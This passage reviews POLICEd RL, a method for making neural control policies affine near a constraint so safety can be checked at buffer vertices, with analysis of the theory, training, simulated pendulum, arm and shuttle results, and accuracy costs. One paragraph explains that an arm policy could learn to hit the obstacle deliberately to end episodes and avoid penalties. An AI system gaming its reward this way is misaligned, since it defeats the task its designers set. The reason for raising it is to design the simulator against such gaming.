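Bouvier and colleagues apply the method to the pole with θ ≤ 0.2 radians as the constraint. Their buffer starts at 0.1 radians with a top speed of 1 rad/s, so β = 10, and they estimate ε = 0.53. The pole's angular acceleration must be at most −1.06 rad/s² at the corners where it is still and −11.06 rad/s² at those where it moves at 1 rad/s. This time the published condition includes the 2ε margin. A policy that meets the condition keeps the pole within the 0.2 radian limit if it reaches 0.1 radians at less than 1 rad/s and the cart's position and speed stay in range. The cart's speed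 can leave that range because stopping a falling pole means accelerating the cart in the direction of the fall. The estimate of ε uses only this policy's actions, not all allowed ones, so it has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

Their other example, a space shuttle landing, shows that the condition can be too strict. The buffer covers the last 50 feet of descent and sinking speeds up to 100 ft/s, so β = 2 per second. At the buffer's fastest corner, the condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 200 ft/s², about six times gravity. The fastest simulated flights start at 500 feet and 400 ft/s, and could reach at most about 435 ft/s when they enter the buffer. According to the paper's equations, lift and drag at that speed can produce a net upward acceleration of only about 180 ft/s². No policy can meet the condition on a buffer that contains such descents, so the theorem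 cannot cover them.

For relative degree 3, where the action sets the rate at which acceleration changes, the buffer has an extra bound, ÿ ≤ −βẏ, so it covers only trajectories that are already braking when they enter.

### How far the word "exact" applies

The vertex test is exact for the affine model. For the real system, the guarantee also depends on ε, r, and assumptions about noise and where trajectories can go.

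Both papers estimate ε by fitting an affine model to sampled transitions. The largest error in the sample can be smaller than the largest error in the buffer, and if ε is too low, the theorem does not apply. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that a sampled ε may be too low for states missing from the data, and recommend overestimating it. Overestimating helps, but a margin chosen by judgement does not prove that ε is high enough, and a very large margin makes the condition harder to satisfy. *POLICEd RL* leaves proven bounds for high-dimensional systems to future work.

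There are several ways to prove a bound on ε:

- **A grid of samples.** Suppose the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state–action pair is within a distance h of a sample. Then ε is at most the largest sampled error plus Lh. With 20 values per variable, the pendulum's four state variables and one action need 3.2 million samples, which is feasible. The paper's robot arm has ten state variables and seven actions, and would need about 10²². The engineer also has to know L, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics.
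- **A formula for the dynamics.** Verification tools can then compute affine bounds with guaranteed errors, as Vertovec and colleagues do for barrier functions. But this gives up the advantage of working with a system that engineers can only simulate or measure.

If the bound is too large to be useful, the engineer can split the buffer into cells, give each cell its own affine model and ε, and test it at its own vertices. The policy is affine on the whole buffer, so the proof works in every cell without retraining. For smooth dynamics, halving the cells' side lengths divides ε by about four but multiplies the number of cells by 16 for the pendulum and by 1,024 for the arm.

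Random sampling gives a weaker result. If none of 10,000 independent random samples exceeds a proposed ε for a model fitted to other data, then with 99% confidence at most 0.05% of the state–action pairs in the buffer do. But a trajectory may pass through those pairs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning. The buffer theorem applies only after the policy has passed the test, so it doesn't cover the learning period.

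A bound on r is easier to prove. If Cs can rise no faster than M, then r = Mδt is wide enough, and M often follows from the motors' limits. Overestimating r only widens the buffer, although this may increase ε. The bound assumes that every action is within its limits. *POLICEd RL* penalizes actions beyond the limits in training but does not clip them, so actions taken outside the buffer are not guaranteed to stay within the limits unless they are clipped at the motor.

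The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics. Suppose a disturbance such as wind can add at most w to the drift. If the engineer measures the drift at the vertices without the disturbance, tightening the requirement to −2ε − w restores the guarantee. In discrete time, the buffer must also be wider by wδt. The policy must then push harder throughout the buffer. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, allows only probabilistic guarantees. *POLICEd RL* suggests that robust control methods could extend the theorem to uncertain dynamics but does not work this out.

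The assumption that trajectories stay in the modelled state space is often the hardest to remove. The pendulum's cart bounces off stops at x = ±1, so its buffer ends at x = ±0.9, and the system leaves the buffer if the cart goes past either end. Proving that this never happens would require a similar test on the buffer's other faces, and a single affine function would have to pass all the tests. An action that pushes the system away from one face may push it towards another, so the existence test would no longer reduce to one comparison, and the engineer would have to solve the full linear program. The simple test also doesn't apply to the faces at x = ±0.9, because the cart's position has relative degree 2. Sometimes a physical limit, such as the range of a robot's joints, keeps trajectories in the modelled state space without the need for such tests.

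The robot arm departs from the theorem in two further ways. First, its obstacle is a box that extends from 0.57 to 0.63 in height, and the buffer extends from 0.57 to 0.67. This leaves no buffer below the obstacle, even though the target is on that side, at a height of 0.5. Second, the state includes seven joint angles and the three coordinates of the arm's tip, which the angles already determine. Most vertices of a buffer in these ten variables combine angles and positions that cannot occur together, so a simulator cannot start from them to measure the drift. The theorem therefore does not establish that the arm is safe, and the evidence for its safety comes from the simulated trials.

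## Training a restricted policy, and what the robot simulations found

A restricted network is affine in the buffer from the first training step, but its actions there may still push the system the wrong way. Training has to find a policy that passes the vertex test in the buffer and still performs its task elsewhere. *POLICEd RL* gives a procedure for this and tries it on two simulated robots.

### Alternating between reward and the vertices

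The procedure alternates between two phases. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, which continues until the reward passes a threshold. The second trains the policy at the buffer's vertices:

1. Place the system at a vertex.
2. Let the policy choose one action, and simulate one time step.
3. If the constrained quantity does not fall by the required amount, store the step with a negative reward.
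4. Update the policy, and repeat until every vertex passes.

Training for reward often breaks the vertex condition, and training at the vertices often lowers the reward, so the program switches between the two phases until the policy meets the vertex condition and earns an acceptable reward.

The velocity-driven cart shows why the restriction helps. Suppose a policy that is affine between p = 3 and p = 4 gives −1 m/s at the first vertex and 0.5 m/s at the second. The second vertex fails, so the penalty lowers the action there. Because the policy is a straight line on this segment, lowering one end also lowers the action everywhere in between. The cart's original, unrestricted policy failed only in the middle, so the vertex phase would not correct it.

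The published pseudocode mistakenly continues its outer loop only while the reward is too low *and* some vertex fails. Because the vertex phase ends only when all vertices pass, the program would stop after that phase even if the reward had fallen too low. The loop should continue while either condition holds, as the paper's text describes.

The pseudocode also picks vertices at random. Reaching all 16 vertices of the pendulum's buffer takes 54 draws on average, and reaching 1,024 vertices would take about 7,700. A program that stops after several passes in a row could miss a bad vertex, so the final test should check every vertex. It should also use the network's output without the random variation that algorithms such as PPO add to actions during training, because that variation could let a bad vertex pass by chance.

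### What can go wrong in training

Starting with a full-sized buffer slows learning, because the network has to learn the task while POLICE keeps it affine over a large region. *POLICEd RL* therefore starts with a buffer of size zero and enlarges it in steps once the reward passes a threshold. If the buffer grows too fast, the reward drops after an enlargement and does not recover. Enlarging the buffer can also make a policy fail a vertex test it had passed. For example, the cart policy u = 11 − 4p passes on [3, 4] but fails on [2.5, 4], because the action at the new vertex is +1. If growth stops before the buffer is wide enough, the system can jump across it in a single step even though every vertex passes. Violations in trial runs despite a perfect vertex score are a sign of this problem.

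A good policy seldom enters the buffer, so ordinary episodes contain few examples from there. *POLICEd RL* starts about one episode in ten inside the buffer. Without these starts, a policy can earn full reward while much of the buffer fails the condition, and this failure shows up only when measured separately inside the buffer. If too many episodes start there, too much of the training covers states the policy will rarely reach, and its reward from normal starting points rises slowly.

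Algorithms such as PPO and TD3 train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Only the actor needs the restriction, because the finished controller does not use the critic. Restricting the critic too would make its estimates affine in the buffer, where the expected reward may drop steeply near the constraint. Its errors there would stay high however long training continued, and would degrade the actor's training.

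Many policies end in tanh, which keeps actions within limits but stops the policy from being affine. Suppose the last layer gives −1 at one vertex, 3 at another and 1 halfway between them. After tanh, the actions at the vertices are −0.76 and 1.00. An affine policy would give their average, 0.12, at the halfway point, but this policy gives 0.76. Comparing the action at the centre of a box-shaped buffer with the average action over its vertices is therefore a quick way to detect the problem, although a match does not prove that the policy is affine. *POLICEd RL* leaves tanh out and penalizes actions beyond the limits instead. If the penalty is too weak, the policy sends commands that the motors cannot carry out.

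The simulator also needs a rule for what happens after a violation. In the pendulum task, a violation ends the episode. The policy earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so ending early reduces its total reward. In the arm task, the policy loses reward at every step in proportion to the hand's distance from the target, so ending early would prevent further losses. The policy could then learn to hit the obstacle on purpose, which would show up as short episodes that end in violations. The arm simulator therefore penalizes a forbidden move and leaves the arm where it was, a rule that *POLICEd RL* calls bouncing.

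The vertex test can wrongly pass a policy when the simulator bounces states off the obstacle. If the policy pushes a state on the constraint line into the obstacle, the simulator returns the same state, so the measured drift is zero, which counts as a pass when ε = 0. The point-mass example in *POLICEd RL* meets these conditions, with ε = 0, two vertices on the line, and a bouncing simulator. The test there has to use the move that the policy attempted, or a violation flag that the simulator sets before the bounce.

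### The inverted pendulum

In the first experiment, a pole leaning between 0.1 and 0.2 radians must not lean any further. Each of five runs used PPO to train one restricted and one ordinary policy, with the same alternating procedure and penalties. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the highest possible reward is 1,000.

Both kinds of policy reached it. By episode 1,180 the restricted policy also met the condition throughout the buffer, and its training stopped. The ordinary policy never met the condition throughout the buffer, and Bouvier writes in his summary that trying to improve that policy made its reward fall sharply after about episode 1,300.

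The best rewards did not distinguish the two policies, so the experiment supports measuring the buffer separately from reward. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a policy can fail the condition in part of the buffer and still never break the constraint. *POLICEd RL* does not report how often the ordinary policy broke the constraint. It is also unclear whether the program required the full 2ε margin at the vertices.

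A second test counted failures to meet a more natural requirement, that the pole stay within 0.2 radians of vertical. This constraint has relative degree 2, so the theorem does not cover it. The restricted policy kept the pole up from a much wider range of starting angles and speeds than the ordinary policy did, including many outside the buffer. In all the trials the cart started at rest at the centre of the track, so they cover only a two-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional state space.

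### The robot arm

The larger experiment simulated a KUKA arm with seven joints. The hand had to reach a fixed target just below a box-shaped obstacle. The policy received the seven joint angles and the hand's three coordinates, and its action was a small change to each joint angle.

TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, trained the policy with and without the restriction. The comparison included two other methods. CPO (constrained policy optimization) treats the constraint as a limit on expected violations, and PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function together with the policy. After training, each method ran for 500 episodes from random joint positions:

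| Method | Constraint respected | Target reached | Reached without violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted TD3 | 100% | 93.4% | 93.4% | −16.2 |
| TD3 | 28.4% | 75.8% | 12.0% | −45.2 |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | −96.7 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 100% | 86.2% | −41.3 |

CPO ranked second at respecting the constraint, but this means little because its arm hardly ever reached the target. The serious competitor is PPO-Barrier, which reached the target in every episode but violated the constraint in 13.8% of them. The restricted policy never violated the constraint and missed the target in 6.6% of episodes.

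The restricted policy also learned from less data. It converged after about 150,000 simulated steps, compared with about 250,000 for PPO-Barrier. CPO ran for an average of four million steps and often failed to converge.

*POLICEd RL* claims the highest rate of reaching the target without a violation "by a 40% margin", and Bouvier's summary repeats the claim, but the table shows a margin of 7.2 percentage points over PPO-Barrier. Without PPO-Barrier, the next-best rate would be 48.8%, for a version of TD3 trained without penalties, and the margin would be 44.6 points. The claim may therefore have been written before PPO-Barrier was added to the comparison. The claim of nearly three times the reward also fits TD3, but PPO-Barrier's average loss is only about 2.5 times the restricted policy's.

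### Restriction without a penalty

The experiment also varied whether training penalized violations. These are the shares of episodes that respected the constraint:

| Policy | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted TD3 | 53.4% | 28.4% |
| Restricted TD3 | 41.6% | 100% |

The restricted policy without a penalty respected the constraint in fewer than half of its episodes. Without a penalty, training has no signal for which way the actions in the buffer should point. This policy also reached the target in only 48.0% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the unrestricted policy without a penalty.

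With the penalty added, the restricted policy respected the constraint every time. This is probably because the policy is a single affine function in the buffer, so a penalty at one state there also corrects the action at many others. In an unrestricted network, the correction may affect only a few nearby linear pieces.

The result for unrestricted TD3 is harder to explain, because the penalty should have made it safer rather than less safe. Its training may have gone badly. An unrestricted network could have represented the same safe policy, since POLICE produces an ordinary network once training ends. The gap between 28.4% and 100% therefore reflects how easily training found a safe policy, and a better-tuned TD3 might have narrowed it. *POLICEd RL* gave the baselines some help by training each with and without bouncing and reporting the better result.

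The figures for TD3 without a penalty also cannot all describe the same 500 episodes. If 53.4% of episodes respected the constraint and 48.8% reached the target without a violation, then 4.6% respected the constraint but did not reach the target. Yet only 0.2% of all episodes failed to reach it.

Another entry in the paper's table is for TD3 trained and scored without penalties. It respected the constraint in 69.2% of episodes, although a change in scoring should not affect how the arm moves. If the two entries come from separate training runs, those runs differ by far more than the margin of about 4 points given for each. That margin is what 500 episodes with a single policy would give, so it does not include variation between training runs. The learning curves average five runs per method, but the table does not show results for each run.

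### What 500 clean episodes can show

The table gives the restricted policy's record as 100% ± 0.0, which overstates how certain the result is. If a policy fails in a fraction q of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 independent episodes is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰. This is 5% when q is about 0.006, so a failure rate of up to 0.6% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Either limit would apply only to this trained network and to starting positions drawn in the same way.

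A valid proof would make such counting unnecessary, but the theorem does not cover the arm, and it is unclear how anyone could have run the vertex test. *POLICEd RL* gives the buffer's size only for the hand's three coordinates, while POLICE needs vertices in all ten state variables. The simplest choice would combine the hand's box with the full range of every joint, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vertices. Most of these would pair joint angles with a hand position that those angles cannot produce, so a simulator could not start from them.

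POLICE can still make the policy affine throughout the buffer, because it needs only the vertices' coordinates. The program could instead start the test from possible arm positions that put the hand at a corner of its box. But those states are not vertices of the ten-dimensional region, so passing the test there would prove nothing about the rest of the region.

*POLICEd RL* does not state which vertices the experiment used or give values of ε or r for the arm. The conference record links to released code, which would be the place to check. The *POLICEd RL* code page for the later paper covers only the pendulum and the shuttle.

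The shape of the arm's buffer is another weakness. It leaves no margin below the obstacle, where the target is, and extends only 0.01 beyond the obstacle on each side, which is one centimetre if the coordinates are in metres. A hand 0.7 m from the base moves that far when the base turns by 0.8 degrees, so it may be able to cross the side of the buffer in a single step.

### A falling pole and a landing shuttle

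In their later paper, Bouvier and colleagues test the version of the method that handles inertia. In the first simulation, a pole that reaches 0.1 radians at less than 1 rad/s must stop before 0.2 radians. They again use PPO to train a restricted and an ordinary policy in the same way, and encourage both to meet the dissipation condition at the vertices.

In a plot of angle against angular velocity, none of the restricted policy's trajectories that enter the buffer cross 0.2 radians, while some of the ordinary policy's do. Bouvier and colleagues do not report how many trajectories they ran or how often the ordinary policy failed, so the plot cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Their explanation of the plot assumes that the restricted policy meets the dissipation condition, and they do not list the accelerations at the vertices.

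The list of corners to test would be short. In the simplest case, the part of the buffer that limits position, speed and higher derivatives has three corners for relative degree 2, five for relative degree 3 and eight for relative degree 4, following the Fibonacci sequence. For the pole, the three corners combine with four for the cart's position and speed, so twelve one-step simulations are enough to test the policy.

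In the second simulation, the policy must land a space shuttle. Each flight starts at 500 feet, at 300 to 400 ft/s and an angle of 10 to 30 degrees below horizontal. The policy controls the angle of attack, the angle at which the shuttle meets the air, and must reduce the vertical speed to 6 ft/s or less for landing. Both policies have three layers of 128 units. The reward penalizes abrupt control changes during the flight, and it penalizes height and vertical speed at the end.

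In the published plots, the restricted policy's flights that enter the buffer slow to a gentle descent, while the ordinary policy's flights hit the ground too fast. In the three flights per policy shown in more detail, the restricted policy levels out and lowers the angle of attack before touchdown, while the ordinary policy keeps the angle at its limit. PPO had trained the ordinary policy for soft landings too, so its crashes suggest that training got stuck, but they do not show that an unrestricted policy cannot land the shuttle.

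The theorem does not support the code page's claim that the buffer guarantees the shuttle never lands faster than 6 ft/s. No policy can meet the theorem's condition for the steepest descents on a buffer this large.

The buffer also conflicts with a lemma in the same paper, which requires the lowest speed in the buffer to be zero or less. The buffer covers descent speeds from 6 ft/s up to a limit of 2 ft/s per foot of height, so it ends at 3 feet, where the limit falls to 6 ft/s. A buffer that reached the ground would not suit a landing either, because the theorem would then keep the shuttle from ever touching down.

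Below 3 feet the policy is unrestricted. A shuttle that leaves the buffer at 6 ft/s and then loses all its lift would hit the ground at about 15 ft/s. The simulated flights in the plots landed softly, but there is no proof that the policy ensures a soft landing in those last three feet.

### Replications and later uses

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published replications of these experiments by other groups and no tests on a physical robot, so the evidence that restricted policies work in control comes from one group's simulations.

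The closest follow-up is mPOLICE, by Ataei and colleagues, which removes the restriction to one region, a limitation that both control papers name. The mPOLICE paper cites both as successful uses of POLICE, but none of its experiments involves control, and nobody seems to have used mPOLICE to train a controller with several buffers.

Physical tests of small learned policies are practical. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, trained policies for a cart-pole and for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, then ran them on real machines without retraining. The networks had two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each. The training program makes many random changes to a network's weights, simulates each version, and shifts the weights towards the versions that do best. It then tests the result in randomly chosen situations. If it finds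 a failure, it adds that situation to the training set and starts again.

The guarantee is statistical. With a chosen confidence, the policy breaks a safety limit or misses its performance target in at most a chosen fraction of situations. The arm's 500 episodes provide the same kind of evidence, but Cao and colleagues specify which starting states and disturbances theirs covers. Their simulations also include errors of about 5% in the sensors and 1% in the motors. Their networks use tanh and have no affine regions, so the physical trials do not test the vertex method. But the trials used a cart-pole, a standard laboratory machine, and tests on a similar one could show whether a restricted policy still satisfies its buffer condition with real sensors, friction and delays.

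## What the restriction costs in accuracy and performance

Forcing a policy to be affine in a buffer can make its actions worse there, and keeping kinks out of the buffer can distort the policy elsewhere. Engineers can estimate the loss inside the buffer with a short calculation before training. They have to measure the loss outside it, because that depends heavily on how training goes.

### Fitting a curve with a straight line

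Suppose the best action at x is x², and the restricted region is an interval of width w. Write x = m + t, where m is the middle of the interval and t runs from −w/2 to w/2. Then

x² = m² + 2mt + t².

The first two terms are affine, so a line can match them exactly. The remainder t² ranges from 0 to w²/4, and the best constant approximation to it is the midpoint, w²/8. The line m² + 2mt + w²/8 is therefore off by at most w²/8.

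No line does better. Let e₋, e₀ and e₊ be the target minus the line at the left end, the middle and the right end. The line's value in the middle is the average of its values at the ends, so the line cancels out of

(e₋ + e₊)/2 − e₀ = w²/4.

If all three errors were smaller than w²/8, the left side would be smaller than w²/4. The worst error is thus 0.125 on an interval of width 1 and about 0.031 on one of width 0.5, so halving the width quarters the error. At a kink, halving the width only halves the error, because the best line for |x| on an interval centred at 0 has a worst error of w/4.

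The same argument gives a quick test for any target. The test takes a good unrestricted policy and two states in the planned buffer, and compares the action halfway between them with the average of the two actions. Every affine policy must differ from the original by at least half that gap at one of the three states. The velocity-driven cart's action is −1 m/s at p = 3 and p = 4 but +1 m/s halfway between them, so any affine replacement differs by at least 1 m/s somewhere. Here the change is an improvement because the original policy drove towards the line, so the reference policy should be one that is already safe, or nearly so. For a fuller estimate, a linear program can find the affine function with the smallest maximum error over thousands of sampled states.

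With several variables, the errors add up. If the best action were the sum of the squares of the state variables, the worst error on a box would be the sum of w²/8 over its sides. The pendulum's buffer is 1.8 wide in cart position, 2 in cart speed, 0.1 in angle and 1.03 in angular velocity, so the worst error would be 1.04. Halving the width in angular velocity, the constrained variable, would reduce this only to 0.94. The true target has different curvatures, but in general a buffer that is thin across the constraint can still be wide along it, and the wide directions then cause most of the misfit.

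### Whether good controllers are affine near a constraint

Model predictive control (MPC) is a useful standard because it computes optimal actions for a known system. At each step, the controller plans the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective over a fixed horizon, applies the first action, and plans again. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) shows that for a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic objective, the optimal action is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state. At the optimum, some of the constraints hold with equality. While the same constraints do so, the optimal action solves a fixed set of linear equations, so it is affine in the state. A new piece can begin only where the set of constraints that hold with equality changes. Explicit MPC computes all the pieces in advance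 and looks up the right one at run time.

Here is a small case. In each one-second step a cart moves from p to p + u, its motor allows at most u = 1.5, and it must not pass p = 4. Its target is at 5, beyond the line, and the cost is (p + u − 5)² + u². Planning one step ahead gives three pieces:

| Position | Constraint that holds with equality | Best action u |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 2 | Motor limit | 1.5 |
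| 2 ≤ p ≤ 3 | None | (5 − p)/2 |
| 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 | Line at p = 4 | 4 − p |

In the last metre the best policy is affine, so restricting the policy to be affine there loses nothing. If the vehicle can also move sideways, it has a second position q, a second motor, a second line at q = 4 and the same kind of cost function. The two coordinates do not interact, so the plane has 3 × 3 = 9 pieces. A buffer along the first line, with p from 3 to 4 and q from 0 to 4, contains three of these pieces. The best sideways speed is 1.5 at q = 0, 1.5 at q = 2 and 0 at q = 4, so by the halfway test an affine policy must be off by at least 0.375 m/s, a quarter of the motor's limit. The error is again in the motion along the wall. With d such coordinates, the buffer would contain 3^(d − 1) pieces.

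Li and You (2026) note in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* that the number of pieces in an explicit MPC law generally grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of inputs and the number of constraints, even though programs can merge some of them. An unrestricted network need not lose any accuracy, since *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a ReLU network of predetermined size can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. A restricted network loses accuracy wherever its buffer contains pieces with different formulas.

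The vertex test also reduces performance. The optimal action in the last metre, 4 − p, carries the cart up to the line and stops it there. This is safe but fails the test, which forbids any movement towards the line inside the buffer. In continuous time, a cart that passes the test and starts outside the buffer can get no further than the buffer's edge. With a buffer 0.1 m wide, the cart stops 1.1 m from its target instead of 1 m, and the squared distance rises by 21%. With a buffer 0.03 m wide, it rises by 6%. This loss comes from the safety condition rather than the affine form, because an unrestricted network that met the same condition would have it too. It matters most when the best place to operate is right at a limit.

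### From wrong actions to lost reward

A wrong action does not reduce the total reward if it is in a state that the system never visits. The total reward that a policy loses is the sum of its losses at each step. The loss at a step is the drop in expected future reward from taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If a policy spends 20 of its 1,000 steps in the buffer, loses at most 0.1 at each of them, and acts optimally elsewhere, it loses at most 2 points. When the reward varies smoothly and the best action is not at a limit, the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error. For a smoothly curved target, halving the width of the region in every direction then divides the error by about 4 and the loss per step by about 16.

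Li and You prove a stronger result for linear systems under MPC. If a policy stays within a sufficiently small δ of the MPC action and within the motors' limits, the system settles into a set around its target whose size is at most proportional to δ. An earlier analysis gave a bound proportional to the square root of δ, which is much larger when δ is small. Li and You also show that the permitted error can grow in proportion to the distance from the target. The fit can therefore be coarser in a buffer far from the target than in one beside it, as long as the actions there remain safe.

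### Why a local restriction has distant effects

In the two-unit cart policy, u = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂, the first unit is h₁ = max(v − 1, 0). It switches along the line v = 1, which runs the whole length of the track. Suppose the buffer covers positions from 3 to 4 and speeds from 0.5 to 2. The unit's sum, v − 1, is −0.5 at two corners of the buffer and 1 at the other two, so the vote is tied. POLICE turns the unit on by adding 0.5 to the sum, which changes the unit to max(v − 0.5, 0) everywhere. A cart at p = −10 moving at 1 m/s now accelerates at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1, although it is 13 metres from the buffer.

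A wider buffer restricts the policy more. If it covers every speed that the cart can reach, say −2 to 2, the shift is 3 and the unit becomes max(v + 2, 0). This unit is on in every reachable state, so its kink disappears from the whole track. The safety theorem requires such a buffer, spanning the state space along the constraint. A first-layer hyperplane that crosses the constraint surface inside the state space also crosses the buffer, so POLICE has to move it. The kinks that can stay are mainly those roughly parallel to the wall.

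In a network with one hidden layer, a kink cannot stop partway, because the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along the hyperplane. A second layer can bend it. The unit

max(v − 1 − max(p − 2, 0), 0)

has its kink at v = 1 as far as p = 2. From there the kink climbs, touches the corner (3, 2) of the original buffer and passes above the rest. The cart keeps its speed rule on most of the track, and the unit is off throughout the buffer. Training has to find such an arrangement, however, and changing biases alone will not create it.

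### What a large restricted network can still represent

The universal approximation theorem, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, take as their starting point, states that networks can approximate a continuous function as closely as desired. A restricted network of sufficient size and depth can do the same at all states in a bounded domain that are farther than some small distance ρ from the region. Inside the region it can compute any affine function a(x). Here is a sketch of a proof:

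1. **Collapse the region.** For a direction n, let c be the largest value of n·x in the region, and put the unit max(n·x − c, 0) in the first layer. It is zero throughout the region and positive beyond it in that direction. With enough directions, every state farther than ρ away turns on enough units to determine its position, while the whole region produces only zeros.
2. **Fit the target outside.** Let g be the target. Away from the region, g(x) − a(x) is a continuous function of the first layer's outputs, so the universal approximation theorem supplies later layers that approximate it and give zero when all those outputs are zero. These layers receive the same input everywhere in the region, so none of their units switches there.
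3. **Add a(x).** Units that stay on over the whole domain can carry x past the other layers unchanged.

For the region [0, 1], the first step needs only max(−x, 0) and max(x − 1, 0). The finished network has no unstable neurons in the region, so POLICE would not change it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be small or that training will succeed. The network also has to make up any difference between a and g within the strip of width ρ. If they differ by 1 m/s at the border and ρ is 0.01 m, the policy changes by an extra 100 m/s per metre there, which a real motor may not be able to follow. Li and You cite a size bound for unrestricted networks. Under that bound, halving the error on a function of bounded slope at fixed depth takes about 4 times the width with four state variables and 32 times with ten. The construction above gives no such bound for restricted networks.

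### Networks that must be easy to certify

Making a network affine in a region is an extreme way to make it easy to check. Even the milder requirement that a fast verifier's bounds be tight has come with large losses of accuracy in image recognition. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that certified models still lose more accuracy than models trained only to withstand attacks.

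Easily certified networks may lose accuracy partly because they cannot express enough. For example, max(x, y) = y + max(x − y, 0) is at most 1 when x and y are between 0 and 1. A verifier that replaces max(x − y, 0) with its linear upper bound, (x − y + 1)/2, gets (x + y + 1)/2 for the whole expression, which reaches 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box when the verifier treats each neuron separately. The limits are weaker for functions of a single input. Any such function that is convex and piecewise linear can be computed by a network for which the tightest of these methods gives exact bounds.

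Verifiers can also bound several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that such methods still give inexact bounds on some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. But for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input polytope, there is a network that computes the function on that polytope and for which these methods give exact bounds. Their construction of this network uses the exact bounds that the verifier is supposed to find, so it is not practical.

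For safety, a bound that is nearly exact is usually enough. Every continuous function can be approximated by a network whose simple interval bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range on every box, a theorem that Hwang and colleagues extend to floating-point arithmetic. The accuracy gap in image recognition therefore probably comes more from training and network size than from any limit on what certifiable networks can express. Baader and colleagues note that training on the loosest bounds has consistently worked better than training on tighter ones, which also suggests that training contributes to the gap.

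These results apply only partly to a restricted policy. Inside its region there are no unstable neurons, so all the methods above are exact except plain interval bounds, which can lose accuracy even on affine layers. The policy avoids the impossibility result there by having no kinks, so it cannot compute max(x, y) in a region that the line x = y crosses. The impossibility result does not limit the policy outside the region, because nobody requires tight bounds there. The positive theorems suggest that certification does not require a fully affine region. A policy with a few kinks in the buffer might fit the best actions better and be nearly as easy to check.

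### What the experiments measured

The clearest figures on accuracy come from the sine task of Ataei and colleagues. They trained their network for 1,000 epochs on 1,024 points of the sine curve, then for up to 200 more with a growing penalty and mPOLICE's corrections. The output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.866, for inputs between π/3 and 3π/4, and stay at or below −0.5 for inputs between 4π/3 and 7π/4.

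| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error outside the two intervals | 0.00437 | 0.00716 | +64% |
| Constraint violation | 0.0260 | 0.0008 | −97% |

The typical error (the square root of the first row) rises from 0.066 to 0.085 on a curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Most of the baseline's violation arose because the requirement contradicts the data. At 3π/4 the sine is 0.707, which misses the required 0.866 by 0.159. The square of that is 0.0253, so even a perfect fit to the data would have had 97% of the baseline's violation. A continuous network that meets the requirement must also be wrong just beyond 3π/4, so some of the added error outside the intervals comes from the requirement and would appear without any affine restriction.

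The comparison may understate the cost, because extra training on the data alone might have lowered the baseline's error. It may also overstate the cost of the corrections, because the penalty may have raised the error by itself. The paper does not include a network trained for the same time with the penalty but without mPOLICE, which would separate these effects. Joining eight evenly spaced points per period with straight lines gives a mean squared error of about 0.0016, so even the baseline was far less accurate than a small network can be. This weakens Ataei and colleagues' reading of the rise in error as a sign that enforcement can reduce expressiveness.

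The robot arm results are similarly hard to interpret. *POLICEd RL* reports an average reward of −16.2 and a completion rate of 93.4% for the restricted policy, compared with −11.1 and 100% for an unrestricted policy, which it treats as an upper bound. The unrestricted policy received no penalty for violations and broke the constraint in nearly a third of its episodes. The obstacle was also placed to block the easy route to the target, so even the best safe policy would have to take a detour from many starting positions. The 5.1-point difference in reward therefore reflects the detour, the restriction, the penalty and random variation between training runs.

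Pairs of policies that differ only in the restriction are more informative, but their rewards point in opposite directions:

| Training | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | −45.7 | −70.1 |
| With a penalty | −45.2 | −16.2 |

The restriction seems to lower the result by 24 points in the first row and raise it by 29 in the second. The increase and the arm's better safety record must both come from how training went. The drop in the first row may be a real effect of the restriction. If the affine region spans the joints' full range, the fit inside it will be poor, because how a joint moves the hand depends on sines and cosines of the angles. Between the first joint's limits of ±2.97 radians, the best straight-line fit to a sine is off by up to 0.62.

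Supervised learning would allow a cleaner measurement because it removes the randomness of exploration. An engineer could take one good, safe policy, train a restricted and an unrestricted network of the same size to imitate it, and compare their errors inside the buffer, just outside it and far away. Repeating this with several buffer widths would show how quickly the restricted network's extra error grows as the buffer widens. Running both networks in the simulator from the same starting states, with the same penalty for violations, would then show how much reward is lost because of that error.

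## Beyond low-dimensional control

The largest restricted policy in the control experiments had ten inputs. A policy that steers by camera has thousands, and a language model has many more. Some obstacles at that scale come from how POLICE does its calculations, and a different formula removes them. Others are harder to remove because they come from the limits of a single affine function, from unknown dynamics, or from the difficulty of describing a dangerous situation in pixels.

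### The corners of a box

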